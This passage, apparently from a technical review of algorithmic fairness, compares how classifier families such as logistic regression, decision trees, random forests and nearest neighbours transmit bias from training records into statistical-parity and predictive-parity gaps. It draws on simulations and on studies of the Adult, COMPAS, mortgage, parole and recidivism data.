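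Wang and colleagues also compared training on complete files with training on anonymised ones, which lacked the five attributes but kept the proxies. When the correlation between attributes and proxies was 0.2 and the bias was at its strongest, training on anonymised files improved predictions by around 25% on average. When the correlation was 0.8, which they call almost unheard of in management research, anonymisation made hardly any difference.

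The weights in the logistic regression explain this. With complete files, the model used the attributes and gave little weight to the proxies. Without the attributes, it gave the proxies more weight, especially when the correlation or the bias was strong.

Unlike the other methods, nearest neighbours sometimes predicted better after training on weakly biased records than after training on unbiased ones. In the discrimination scenarios, the bias can affect the method only through the neighbours' labels and the choice of k, which Wang and colleagues selected by cross-validation from values between 1 and 70. They suspect that the biased labels happened to produce a better k, but they did not test this. Nearest neighbours also had the worst results of the five methods on unbiased records, so the method had less accuracy to lose. Its apparent resistance to weak bias is therefore not a good reason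 to prefer it.

These results do not show either fairness gap, because they give precision on true labels (the share of picks that were correct) only for all candidates together. A method that was right 55% of the time might have picked almost no excluded candidates, or it might have made its mistakes evenly on both sides of the threshold. The simulation records which side each candidate falls on, so anyone who reran it could calculate both gaps by counting the picks and the correct picks on each side.

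## Whether the kind of bias in the data changes the answer

The seven-classifier experiment introduced a difference in base rates and left every label correct. In other data, a committee may mark suitable people as unsuitable, good candidates may never enter the files, clerks may mistype labels at random, or a strong proxy may reveal a person's group. Researchers have introduced each of these faults into training data, but most tested random forests and support vector machines instead of nearest neighbours and single trees.

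### Exact recipes for deletions and flips

The experiments in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* use Blum and Stangl's model. The test records stay as they were, and only group B's training records change. Three numbers control the changes:

- β₊, the probability of keeping a record with a favourable label;
- β₋, the probability of keeping a record with an unfavourable label;
- ν, the probability of flipping a favourable label to unfavourable.

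The researchers tried every combination of β₊ and β₋ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and, separately, ten values of ν from 0 to 0.9. That gives 110 versions of each data set, and they repeated everything five times.

Let p be a person's true probability of a favourable label, and suppose that the features reveal both p and the group. After deletions, people in group B with the same features have a favourable label with probability:

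β₊p / (β₊p + β₋(1 − p))

The best rule for the altered records selects a person if their probability of a positive label in those records is at least 0.5, so a member of group B needs a true probability of at least β₋/(β₊ + β₋). For flips, the minimum true probability is 0.5/(1 − ν), by Gao and colleagues' formula.

Ceccon and colleagues delete members of group B regardless of label, which makes β₊ equal to β₋ and leaves the requirement at 0.5. Random noise that flips the same share of positive and negative labels also leaves it at 0.5, as long as that share is below half.

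The table applies these formulas to two equally suitable groups whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It compares the best rule for the altered records with a classifier that copies the label of one similar person from the same group, as nearest-neighbour classifiers with k = 1 and fully grown trees roughly do. Precision is measured against the true labels.

| Change to the training records | True probability needed in group B (best rule) | Statistical-parity gap, best rule | Statistical-parity gap, copying | Predictive-parity gap, best rule | Predictive-parity gap, copying |
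|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete half of group B at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete a quarter of B's favourable records | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Flip a quarter of B's favourable labels | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Delete half of B's favourable records | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Flip half of B's favourable labels | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | undefined | 0 |
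| Delete half of B's unfavourable records | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Flip 20% of all labels, both groups | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying never gives a larger statistical-parity gap here, but how much it helps depends on the bias in the data. The two classifiers' gaps differ by 0.02 when a quarter of the favourable records are missing and by 0.25 when half of the favourable labels are wrong. Flips do more damage than deletions of the same size because they sharply reduce even the strongest candidates' apparent probability. A candidate with a true probability of 0.95 appears to have a probability of 0.90 after half of the favourable records disappear, but 0.48 after half of the favourable labels flip.

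The experiments provide little evidence about the three main families, because the underlying classifiers were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, with no nearest-neighbour classifier or tree. They mainly compared methods that correct for unfairness, many of which became less fair and less accurate as the planted bias grew. Plain logistic regression stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than classifiers designed for fairness.

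One theoretical result in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* applies to every family of classifiers. It concerns reweighing, which weights training records so that label and group are statistically independent. After some records are deleted, a classifier's reweighted loss on the remaining records is between α²/4 and 4/α times its loss on the original data, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. This range is too wide to rank classifiers. In the Adult data, α is about 0.08, so the reweighted loss could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 51 times the original.

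### Flipped labels in five data sets

Ceccon and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine on five tabular data sets after flipping 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels. They left the group attribute out of the inputs and did not flip the test labels. Each cell in the table shows the statistical-parity gap with 0%, 20% and 100% of those labels flipped.

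| Data and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.24 | 0.17, 0.19, 0.24 |
| Adult, married and unmarried | 0.37, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.38 | 0.36, 0.37, 0.39 |
| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 0.26, 0.28, 0.12 | 0.21, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.00 |
| Crime (violent crime by community), by ethnicity | 0.62, 0.63, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.70 |
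| Folktables (employment), white and other | 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.09 |
| German Credit, over 25 and younger | 0.06, 0.11, 0.27 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.31 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.30 |

Outside COMPAS, the three models' gaps never differ by more than 0.04. The largest of these differences are in German Credit, where the gaps vary by about 0.1 from one repetition to the next. The gaps depend far more on the data set than on which of these models is used.

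The gaps for men and women in the Adult data look surprisingly small, given that the last figure comes from records with no high-earning women. They are small because the models selected few women to begin with. Once a group's selection rate reaches zero, the gap equals the other group's selection rate and cannot grow further. True-positive rates show the damage better. With every label flipped, the share of high-earning women whom the models found fell from 0.53 to 0.05 with logistic regression, from 0.54 to 0.04 with the random forest and from 0.53 to 0.03 with the support vector machine. Overall balanced accuracy fell by only four percentage points in each model, so an analyst who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the drop in true-positive rates.

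With 20% of the labels flipped, the same rate fell by 13 points for logistic regression and by 11 for each of the other two models. The gap in balanced accuracy between men and women was at most 0.01 at the start and rose to 0.05 or 0.06 in all three models. These differences between models are too small to rank them.

COMPAS is the exception. With 80% of the labels flipped, the gap was 0.18 for logistic regression, 0.16 for the random forest and 0.02 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine looks fairest because it predicted that almost everyone would reoffend. It correctly identified 3% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and 1% of the Black ones, compared with 33% and 11% for logistic regression. The flips hurt white defendants too because the other features in COMPAS reveal race only weakly, so a model trained to predict reoffending more often for Black defendants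 also predicts it more often for white defendants.

This experiment did not include nearest neighbours or a single tree, so it does not test the prediction from the calculations above. The forest is a poor substitute for a fully grown tree because it takes a vote across many trees instead of copying individual training labels. The calculations suggest that, when many labels are wrong, nearest neighbours with k = 1 and a fully grown tree would have smaller statistical-parity gaps than these three models, while a large k or a well-pruned tree would have gaps closer to theirs.

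### Missing records and strong proxies

Removing members of the disadvantaged group at random did much less harm than flipping their labels, as the formula predicts. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted 80% of the group's training records, the statistical-parity gap changed by at most 0.06 for any model on tabular data, and usually by 0.02 or less.

The models differed more when the group was completely absent from the training data. The gap never moved by more than 0.02 with logistic regression or 0.04 with the support vector machine, but with the random forest it moved by up to 0.09, falling from 0.62 to 0.53 in the Crime data. The difference in true-positive rates between men and women in the Adult data changed more, rising from 0.10 to 0.30 with the forest and from 0.08 to 0.21 with logistic regression. The forest is probably more affected because it can learn separate patterns for two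 groups through proxies, whereas logistic regression uses the same weights for both.

With nearest neighbours, deleting a group's records also leaves its members with more neighbours from the other group, which can help if the group's own labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues found something similar with logistic regression. With 20% of the labels flipped, removing the whole disadvantaged group from the training data reduced the difference in true-positive rates by 0.13 for marital status in the Adult data and by 0.11 in the Crime data, although the Crime figure varied a lot between repetitions. They warn against treating this as a reason to neglect inclusion.

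They measure proxy strength by the AUC of the classifier that predicts the group, which is the probability that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the features carry no information about the group, and 1 means they separate the groups perfectly. The AUC was 0.93 for gender and 0.99 for marital status in the Adult data and 0.98 in the Crime data, but only 0.69 in COMPAS and 0.68 in Folktables. With all favourable labels flipped, logistic regression's true-positive rates differed between groups by 0.55 to 0.67 in the Adult and Crime data, but by only 0.15 in COMPAS and 0.09 in Folktables.

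Data sets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so the researchers also removed features one at a time, starting with the one most closely correlated with the group. Label flips had less effect on logistic regression after these removals in both the Adult and Folktables data. For tabular data, they report this experiment only for logistic regression, so it doesn't show whether proxies affect other classifier families differently.

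Their second procedure adds a proxy instead of removing one, and they used it to test ways of detecting bias. The new feature is the group, coded as 0 or 1, plus random noise from a bell curve, and less noise makes it a stronger proxy. To see how it could affect two of the main families, suppose the groups are equally large, their recorded base rates are 0.60 and 0.30 as in the flipped-label example, and the new feature is the only useful one.

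A stronger proxy for group membership can reverse which of two classifiers has the larger statistical-parity gap. When the proxy feature's correlation with the group is 0.25, a tree with one cut rejects everyone and has no gap, while a 1-nearest neighbour classifier using only that feature has a gap of about 0.02. At a correlation of 0.50, the cut puts 72% of each group on the correct side. The recorded base rate on group A's side is then 0.52, just high enough for the tree to select the people there, and its gap rises to 0.44. The nearest-neighbour gap rises only to about 0.08, and would be smaller if ten irrelevant features also counted towards the distance.

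### Random noise in labels and group membership

Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, tested noise that favours neither group. They randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, the group-attribute entries, or both. The models were again a random forest, a support vector machine and logistic regression. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and OULAD, which contains 31,482 records of students on online courses. They split the records into training and test sets ten times at each noise level.

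Label noise reduced accuracy for all three models on every data set except COMPAS, where the trend was less clear. Noise in the group attribute hardly affected accuracy. The random forest was less accurate than the other two models on every data set except German Credit.

Their fairness measure was the average absolute odds difference, which is the mean of the absolute differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. It mostly stayed level or fell slightly as noise increased, whichever model they used. In OULAD, logistic regression had slightly higher values than the other two models. Adding noise to both labels and groups gave much the same results as adding it to labels alone.

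These results are hard to interpret because Vargas and Delgadillo added the noise before splitting the data, so the test records contain the same errors. Measured accuracy then falls even if the decisions don't change. A classifier that is right for 85% of people would score 57% after 40% of the test labels flip.

Errors in the test data also change the measured fairness gap. Suppose half of group A and 30% of group B are suitable, and a classifier selects 80% of the suitable and 20% of the unsuitable members of group A, but 67% and 7% in group B. The average absolute odds difference is 0.13. If 40% of the test labels flip at random, it rises to 0.25, although every applicant gets the same decision. Errors in the group attribute have the opposite effect. With equally large groups, flipping 40% of the entries would shrink a measured statistical-parity gap of 0.25 to 0.05, because each recorded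 group becomes a mixture of both real ones. A stable measurement may therefore hide a real change in the decisions. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that their measure may indicate fairness where there is none.

The results also don't cover nearest neighbours or single trees, which random noise in the training labels could affect very differently from logistic regression. Suppose the true base rates are 0.60 and 0.30 and the features reveal only the group. Flipping 40% of the training labels at random changes the recorded rates to 0.52 and 0.46. These are still on opposite sides of 0.5, so a logistic regression with enough records keeps its statistical-parity gap of 1. For nearest neighbours, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.06 with k = 1, and from 0.74 to about 0.18 with k = 15. The nearest-neighbour classifiers look fairer only because the noise makes their decisions more random.

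### Penalised loan applicants

In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) generated their own records with an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals who follow set rules. For example, members of group A start with more wealth and are more likely to have a job, a car and a house. Each applicant gets a qualification score, and the simulated lender approves those above a threshold.

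The researchers added explicit prejudice by raising group A's scores and lowering group B's by the same percentage (0%, 40%, 50% or 60%). They varied group A's share of the population from 0.5 to 0.8. They also flipped 5% of all labels at random to imitate recording errors.

The table shows results for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, without correction for unfairness. The gaps are calculated from the approval rates and precision that Inácio and colleagues report.

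| Group A's share | Score change | Approved, A | Approved, B | Statistical-parity gap | Precision, A | Precision, B | Predictive-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.630 | 0.147 | 0.483 | 0.942 | 0.976 | −0.034 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.718 | 0.055 | 0.663 | 0.941 | 0.636 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.718 | 0.037 | 0.681 | 0.928 | 0.364 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.585 | 0.156 | 0.429 | 0.933 | 0.873 | 0.060 |
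| 0.6 | 40% | 0.668 | 0.039 | 0.629 | 0.948 | 0.722 | 0.226 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.754 | 0.050 | 0.704 | 0.941 | 0.391 | 0.550 |

Prejudice in the scores increased both gaps much more than the small change in group sizes did, which fits the finding that biased labels matter more than missing records. The precision figures for group B need caution because, with equal groups and a 60% score change, the model approved only about 22 members of group B in the test data. About 5% of group B had a recorded approval, which is roughly what the random flips alone would produce, so much of the apparent loss of precision may come from mistaken labels. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of labels without the score penalty, so approving a qualified applicant whom the lender penalised counts as an error.

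The simulation included one single-tree model, a Hoeffding tree, which learns from a stream of records and adds a split only after enough of them have arrived. Without correction, it also strongly favoured group A. But it received its records in small batches, while XGBoost received them all at once, so a difference between the two could just as easily come from how the records were supplied as from the type of model. The simulation did not include logistic regression or nearest neighbours.

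### When the test labels are biased too

A firm that checks its classifiers against the committee's own verdicts has the same problem as the loan simulation. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculate how wrong such a check can be. They study court records, where the recorded label is rearrest and the true label is reoffending. To keep the main derivation simple, they assume that no arrest is false and that offences go unrecorded only among white defendants.

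For one group, let p₁₁ be the share of people whom the classifier flags and whose recorded label is positive, and p₀₁ the share whom it flags and whose recorded label is negative. Let α now stand for the share of people whose positive outcome the records miss. Precision on recorded labels is p₁₁/(p₁₁ + p₀₁). If the classifier flags none of the missed people, this is also the true precision. If it flags all of them, α moves from the errors to the correct predictions. This gives the limits:

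p₁₁/(p₁₁ + p₀₁) ≤ true precision ≤ (p₁₁ + α)/(p₁₁ + p₀₁)

For white defendants, COMPAS had a false-positive rate of 0.23 and a false-negative rate of 0.48. Combined with a recorded rearrest rate of 39%, these imply a precision of 0.59. Fogliato and colleagues show that if white and Black defendants really reoffend equally often, α must be 0.12, and true precision for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.94. They found that for most ways of dividing the missed reoffenders between high and low scores, the differences between the groups would be larger than the recorded ones.

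The same arithmetic applies in hiring, where a positive label is favorable, as in court, where it is unfavorable. Suppose two classifiers each select 100 people from each group, and 80 of those 100 have the label "suitable". Both classifiers then have a predictive-parity gap of zero on the recorded labels. If the hiring committee wrongly rejected 15 suitable members of group B, and the first classifier selects 12 of them while the second selects 3, true precision in group B is 0.92 for the first and 0.83 for the second. If group A's labels are correct, the true gaps (group A minus group B) are −0.12 and −0.03. Someone who has only the recorded labels cannot detect these gaps or the difference between the classifiers.

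Random label flips are less troublesome. If the committee wrongly rejected a random share ν of group B's suitable members, recorded precision in that group is, on average, 1 − ν times true precision for every classifier. The ranking of classifiers by precision within group B therefore stays the same, although the gap between the groups may have the wrong sign. Errors that depend on people's features, such as extra harshness towards applicants from one district, can also change the ranking. Wrong test labels do not affect the statistical-parity gap, but the measured gap is still misleading if the test records leave out some of group B's strongest candidates.

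*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* and Ceccon and colleagues both test on labels without planted errors, which makes their comparisons more reliable than those of Vargas and Delgadillo or Inácio and colleagues. However, Ceccon and colleagues point out that their unbiased test sets are random samples of the original data. The original COMPAS labels record rearrests, so an experiment can keep planted bias out of its test set and still measure precision against labels that Fogliato and colleagues question.

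## Comparisons on real education, income, credit and justice records

Nobody knows how much bias real school, income or court records contain, or what kind it is. Researchers who train several classifiers on such records can see whether the fairness gaps differ, but they cannot compare those gaps with the gap that unbiased records would have produced.

### Logistic regression against trees and forests

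In *FAIREDU*, Pham, Do and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest on seven data sets. Four come from education: grades at two Portuguese schools, university dropout, online courses (OULAD) and records from Dai Nam University in Hanoi. The others are Adult, COMPAS and a set of credit card defaults. Each data set had two or three group attributes, such as gender, age or disability, which gave 15 comparisons in total. They trained on 85% of the records, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 100 runs.

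Logistic regression had the largest gaps overall and the decision tree the smallest, on the statistical-parity gap, the ratio of selection rates and two measures based on error rates. The paper gives exact gaps for each data set only for logistic regression. Its statistical-parity gaps ranged from 0.02 (age, in the credit card data) to 0.41 (gender, in the dropout data) and averaged 0.15.

Pham and colleagues attribute the result to the linearity of logistic regression. They argue that it applies the same weights to everybody, and so reproduces and may amplify any link between a group and the outcome, while a tree can adapt to local patterns. Their experiment does not isolate this cause. A direct test would add products of features to the logistic regression, so that a feature's effect could vary between people, and check whether the gap shrinks. It would also hold constant the number of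 people selected, which differed a lot among their three models.

The paper reports accuracy and recall (the true-positive rate) for each model. If r is the base rate, the share of people selected is:

2 × r × recall + 1 − r − accuracy

In the Adult data, r is about 0.24, which gives the last two columns below.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall | Share selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
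| Logistic regression | 0.821 | 0.417 | 14% | 0.71 |
| Decision tree | 0.806 | 0.525 | 21% | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.816 | 0.246 | 6% | 0.92 |

Two thirds of the people in the data are men. Even if everyone the forest selected were a man, its statistical-parity gap could not exceed 0.10, because it selects so few people. The gap for logistic regression was 0.17, so the forest's low selection rate explains why its gap is smaller on these data. The same explanation does not work for the tree, which selected the most people.

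Ceccon and colleagues also trained logistic regression and a forest on the Adult data, and found a gap of 0.18 for each. The forest in *FAIREDU* was probably much more restricted than theirs, although Pham and colleagues do not state its settings. If so, the comparison between the two models depends on how the analyst sets up the forest.

As with Cunningham and Delany's forest, the logistic regression's gap on the Adult data is slightly smaller than the gap in the records, but the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is worse. Pham and colleagues' figures imply that the model selected about 19% of men and 3% of women, a ratio of about a seventh, compared with more than a third in the records.

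The paper's proposed correction method is the closest thing to a test of linearity. It fits a linear regression of each feature on the group attributes, subtracts the predicted values, and drops the group attributes. For logistic regression, this reduced the gap between men and women in the Adult data from 0.17 to 0.02, and the gap by disability in OULAD from 0.30 to 0.02. Linear associations between features and groups therefore accounted for most of the gap in those cases. This is unsurprising for a model that can use only linear associations, and it does not explain why the tree's gaps were smaller.

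The averages across data sets can also be misleading. For gender, the dropout data alone account for nearly half of logistic regression's average on the ratio measure, because a ratio has no upper limit. Some of the education data sets are also very small, such as the Dai Nam records, which include 49 women, so each test set contained about seven.

### Gaps in the data and gaps in the predictions

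*Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) compared the gap in the training labels with the gap in the predictions. The study used logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost, which combines simple models, each trained with more weight on the examples earlier ones got wrong. It covered eight combinations of data set and group attribute, drawn from five data sets, and repeated each one 50 times.

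Shome and colleagues found that trees and forests had smaller gaps than the other two models in several cases, and sometimes smaller gaps than the data itself. The result for trees agrees with that of Pham and colleagues, but Shome and colleagues also show the gaps only in charts.

Shome and colleagues mainly analyse the correlation between the gap in the training data and the gap in the predictions. When they trained on small samples, runs with a larger gap in the data also tended to have a larger gap in the predictions, but the correlation weakened as the samples grew. They conclude that, with enough data, models learn to avoid some of the bias in their training records.

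The conclusion does not follow, because a correlation across runs does not measure the average size of the gap. Large random samples from the same records are nearly alike. With three quarters of the Adult data in each training set, the gap between men and women in the training labels varies by only about 0.002 from run to run. With a tenth of that amount, it varies by about 0.013. Because the label gap varies so little in the larger samples, the correlation would fall even if every model reproduced the recorded gap in full.

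Random splitting can make the correlation negative. If more high-earning men than usual are in the training set, fewer are left for the test set, where the researchers measure the model's gap. Shome and colleagues found more negative correlations in the larger data sets and took them as a sign that the models had reduced the bias.

They also assume that a model trained on unbiased data cannot be biased against a group. Haider and colleagues' simulation of college applicants is a counterexample, because it produced gaps even though the labels were correct and the base rates were equal.

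*From Data to Decision* (Mihalache, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, made a smaller comparison of three models on the Adult data. All three used default settings, apart from extra iterations for logistic regression. Women's selection rate was between 0.30 and 0.41 times men's, depending on the model, compared with 0.36 in the training records. Mihalache concludes that all three models amplified the bias, but at least one reduced it on this measure, since a ratio of 0.41 is closer to parity than 0.36.

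The thesis's figures imply that logistic regression selected about 28% of Asian and Pacific Islander people, which matches their recorded share, but only about 5% of American Indian people, whose recorded share was 12%. The gap between these groups grew from 0.16 in the records to 0.23 in the model's selections. American Indian people make up about 1% of the records, so the 5% probably represents fewer than ten people in the test set.

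### When researchers also vary thresholds and corrections

In *FairGridSearch*, Ma, Ermakova and Fabian (2024) varied the decision threshold and the method for reducing unfairness as well as the classifier. They tested 930 models for each of the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data sets, using six classifier families with four settings each, five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and nine methods for reducing unfairness. The families were logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting, support vector machine, naive Bayes and TabTransformer, a neural network for tables.

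In this study, no classifier family consistently responded best to the fairness corrections. The corrections made logistic regression fairer on Adult and German Credit but not on COMPAS, and gradient boosting fairer on Adult and COMPAS but not on German Credit. These results do not show how the families' gaps compare without correction.

Ma and colleagues also mention a 2018 dissertation that compared four classifier families on four data sets and judged logistic regression the most versatile, with high accuracy and fairness. That is nearly the opposite of Pham and colleagues' ranking.

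The decision threshold mattered too. Thresholds that gave the highest accuracy could make the fairness measures very unstable, while thresholds with more stable fairness measures tended to limit accuracy. A comparison that uses a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier family may therefore rank the families differently from one that uses 0.4.

The corrections did little to equalise precision or false omission rates, particularly on COMPAS. On the Adult data, models with a smaller statistical-parity gap tended to have a larger gap in false omission rates, a trade-off we would expect from the accounting identity.

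For each data set, Ma and colleagues selected the model with the lowest combined penalty for inaccuracy and unfairness. On COMPAS, they selected a gradient boosting model with two corrections, which had an absolute predictive-parity gap of 0.002. They chose it from 930 candidates using the same 6,150 defendants on whom they measured the gap, so the small gap is probably due in part to luck.

### Mortgages and credit files

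In *Predictably Unequal*, a study of default on US mortgages, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways a more flexible classifier can change a fairness gap. It may capture the relationship between features and default more accurately. Or, in what they call triangulation, it may use a combination of other features to predict a characteristic that the lender has left out, such as race.

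A classifier's flexibility alone can have a large effect. Suppose the risk of default, in per cent, is the square of a person's debt score in both groups. Everyone in group A has a score of 2 and a risk of 4%. Half of group B have a score of 1 and a risk of 1%, and the other half a score of 3 and a risk of 9%. If the groups are the same size, the best-fitting straight line predicts risks of 0.5%, 4.5% and 8.5% for scores of 1, 2 and 3.

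A lender that approves anyone with a predicted risk below 4.25% would reject all of group A and approve half of group B if it predicted risk with the straight line. If it used a model that follows the curve, it would approve all of group A and still half of group B. The statistical-parity gap would move from −0.50 to 0.50, although group membership makes no difference to anyone's risk once the score is known.

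Triangulation requires a difference between the groups that the recorded features don't explain. If people in group B lose their jobs more often and the data do not include job security, a forest can use location, income and loan size together to identify likely members of group B and raise their predicted risk. Adding race to the simpler model can separate the two explanations. If its predictions then resemble the forest's, triangulation accounts for much of the original difference between the two models.

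According to Lee and Floridi's *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (2020), a 2017 version of Fuster and colleagues' study found that a random forest increased lending to both white applicants and racial minorities. The gap between the groups could still have grown or shrunk, depending on whose approval rate rose by more percentage points.

Bono, Croxson and Giles, researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, simulated a similar change in *Algorithmic Fairness in Credit Scoring*, using the credit files of 800,000 borrowers. They found that ensembles, which combine many models, were more accurate than logistic regression and neither amplified nor eliminated bias as measured by accuracy and error rates in each group. The result does not show whether gaps in selection rates or precision changed, because equal changes in error rates do not guarantee equal changes in either.

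Lee and Floridi's experiment covers all three main families of classifier. They trained an unpenalised logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 5, a decision tree, naive Bayes and a random forest on the same sample of 2011 US mortgage applications, and compared Black applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants. Pham, Shome, Ma, Mihalache and their colleagues all left out nearest neighbours.

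The sample is not suited to estimating the gap a lender would see, and Lee and Floridi say they use it only to demonstrate a method. Lenders approved 75.6% of the applications in the full data, but the sample contains 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied. Sampling equal numbers divides every applicant's odds of approval by about 3.1. A predicted probability of 0.5 in the sample therefore corresponds to 0.756 in the full data, so all five classifiers apply a much stricter standard than they would with the full data.

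The racial mix of applicants matters particularly for nearest neighbours. White applicants make up 90.7% of the sample, so if the features reveal little about race, a Black applicant's five nearest neighbours will include fewer than one other Black applicant on average, and white applicants' labels will decide most votes.

The labels record whether the lender approved the application. The public data do not include later defaults, so precision here measures agreement with lenders' past decisions.

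### Parole decisions in New York

Two studies of the justice system can be used to compare both fairness gaps across classifiers. In *Accuracy-Fairness Tradeoff in Parole Decision Predictions*, Gardner, Gursoy and Kakadiaris used nearly 33,000 parole decisions from 2012 to 2016 to train and test a logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine. The features were the facility, the crime and its class, the type of interview, the number of charges, race and sex. They tuned every model by cross-validation on the same 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%.

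The four models were right in 76.6% to 77.1% of cases. The board denied parole in 76.2% of cases, so a rule that always predicted denial would have been almost as accurate. With such weak features, the models predicted parole for only about 5% or 6% of people, although the board granted it to 24%.

Gardner and colleagues report each group's rates relative to those of white prisoners or of women. Their other figures can be used to convert these ratios into approximate gaps. For logistic regression, a recall of 0.14 and a precision of 0.59 imply that the model predicted parole for about 5.7% of all prisoners. White prisoners received 45% of these predictions and made up 34% of the records, so the model predicted parole for about 7.5% of them. The rate for Black prisoners was 0.42 times as high, or about 3.2%. The statistical-parity gap is therefore about 0.04.

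The selection gap, calculated the same way, is 0.03 for the tree and the forest and 0.05 for the support vector machine. The gap in precision (predictive parity) is about 0.04 for the tree and the forest, 0.01 for the support vector machine and −0.01 for logistic regression. The models with smaller selection gaps had larger precision gaps.

The precision gaps are uncertain because the classifiers selected few Black prisoners in the test set. Logistic regression, for example, selected only about 90. The standard errors of the precision gaps are around 0.06, larger than any of the gaps themselves. The selection gaps are much more reliable, with standard errors below 0.01.

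The selection gaps between the sexes are far larger. Women were 6% of the prisoners, and the models selected them at 8 to 17 times the rate of men. The statistical-parity gap favored women by about 0.27 for logistic regression, 0.30 for the forest, 0.32 for the tree and 0.49 for the support vector machine. The gap differed by more than 0.20 between models with nearly the same accuracy.

The classifiers also differed on Asian or Pacific Islander prisoners, a group of only 162, with about 30 in the test set. Logistic regression predicted parole for roughly 60% of this group and the decision tree for 25%. Logistic regression gives even a very small racial group its own weight. A tree gains hardly any purity from a split that separates 162 records from 33,000, so it is less likely to treat the group separately. With only about 30 people in the test set, chance may also explain part of the difference.

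As with the mortgage data, the labels are past decisions, so precision measures agreement with the board.

### Reoffending and the test of linearity

In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) used US National Institute of Justice records to predict whether people would return to prison. The four models were logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting and linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis separates the classes with a straight boundary, as logistic regression does, but derives it from the averages and spread of the features in each class.

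All four models predicted the favourable outcome, that a person will not return, more often for white people than for Black people. The statistical-parity gap was 0.02 for logistic regression, 0.05 for linear discriminant analysis and gradient boosting, and 0.06 for the forest.

These results don't suggest that linearity causes large gaps. Of the two linear models, logistic regression had the smallest gap of any classifier, and linear discriminant analysis had almost the same gap as gradient boosting. Logistic regression may be a special case, because its accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 71.5% for linear discriminant analysis. The two methods usually perform similarly, so the logistic regression probably had not finished training or had badly scaled features.

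Joshi's definition of predictive parity and the formula for the predictive-parity gap both cover only people who received the favourable prediction. By that definition, favourable predictions were correct more often for white people, with a gap of 0.05 for logistic regression, 0.03 for linear discriminant analysis and 0.01 for each of the other two classifiers. However, a later table gives the same four figures for the opposite prediction, that a person will return.

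The original definition is almost certainly correct, because it makes the other results consistent. A model's selection rate, accuracy and precision in a group determine that group's base rate, which must be the same for every model because the people are the same. With the original definition, the figures for linear discriminant analysis, the forest and gradient boosting all imply that about 43% of white people and 41% of Black people did not return. With the opposite definition, the three models' figures imply anything from 38% to 45% for white people. The original definition gives a base-rate gap of only 0.02, so the forest's selection gap was about three times as large as the difference in the records.

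Joshi tested each gap for statistical significance by dividing the data into 250 parts and comparing average rates across them. The reported test statistics are too large. For linear discriminant analysis, the statistic for the selection gap is 87, but it should be about 8 given the number of people and their selection rates. Joshi reports 250,000 records in the text, but the tables of predictions add up to 25,750. The selection gaps of 0.05 and 0.06 are still much too large to be due to chance. The precision gaps have standard errors of about 0.01, so the gaps for the forest and gradient boosting could be due to chance.

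Joshi also changed each person's recorded race and checked whether the prediction changed. Entering Black people as white changed 354 of 14,801 predictions by linear discriminant analysis, all from favourable to unfavourable, and would have widened its selection gap from 0.05 to 0.07. Gradient boosting's predictions also changed mostly to unfavourable, while the forest's changed about equally in both directions. The gap against Black people therefore came from the other features, and the first two models' use of race partly offset it. Removing race from the inputs could widen those models' selection gaps, although retraining would also change their other weights.

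### Whether the two gaps rank the classifiers alike

The table lists the gaps from these studies. The parole figures are the approximations calculated above, and the Adult figure for the forest is the upper limit set by the number of people it selected.

| Data and groups | Settings | Gap | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, white and Black (Gardner and colleagues) | Tuned | Statistical parity | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Support vector machine 0.05 |
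| | | Predictive parity | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Support vector machine 0.01 |
| Parole, women and men (Gardner and colleagues) | Tuned | Statistical parity | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Support vector machine 0.49 |
| | | Predictive parity | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.03 | Support vector machine −0.14 |
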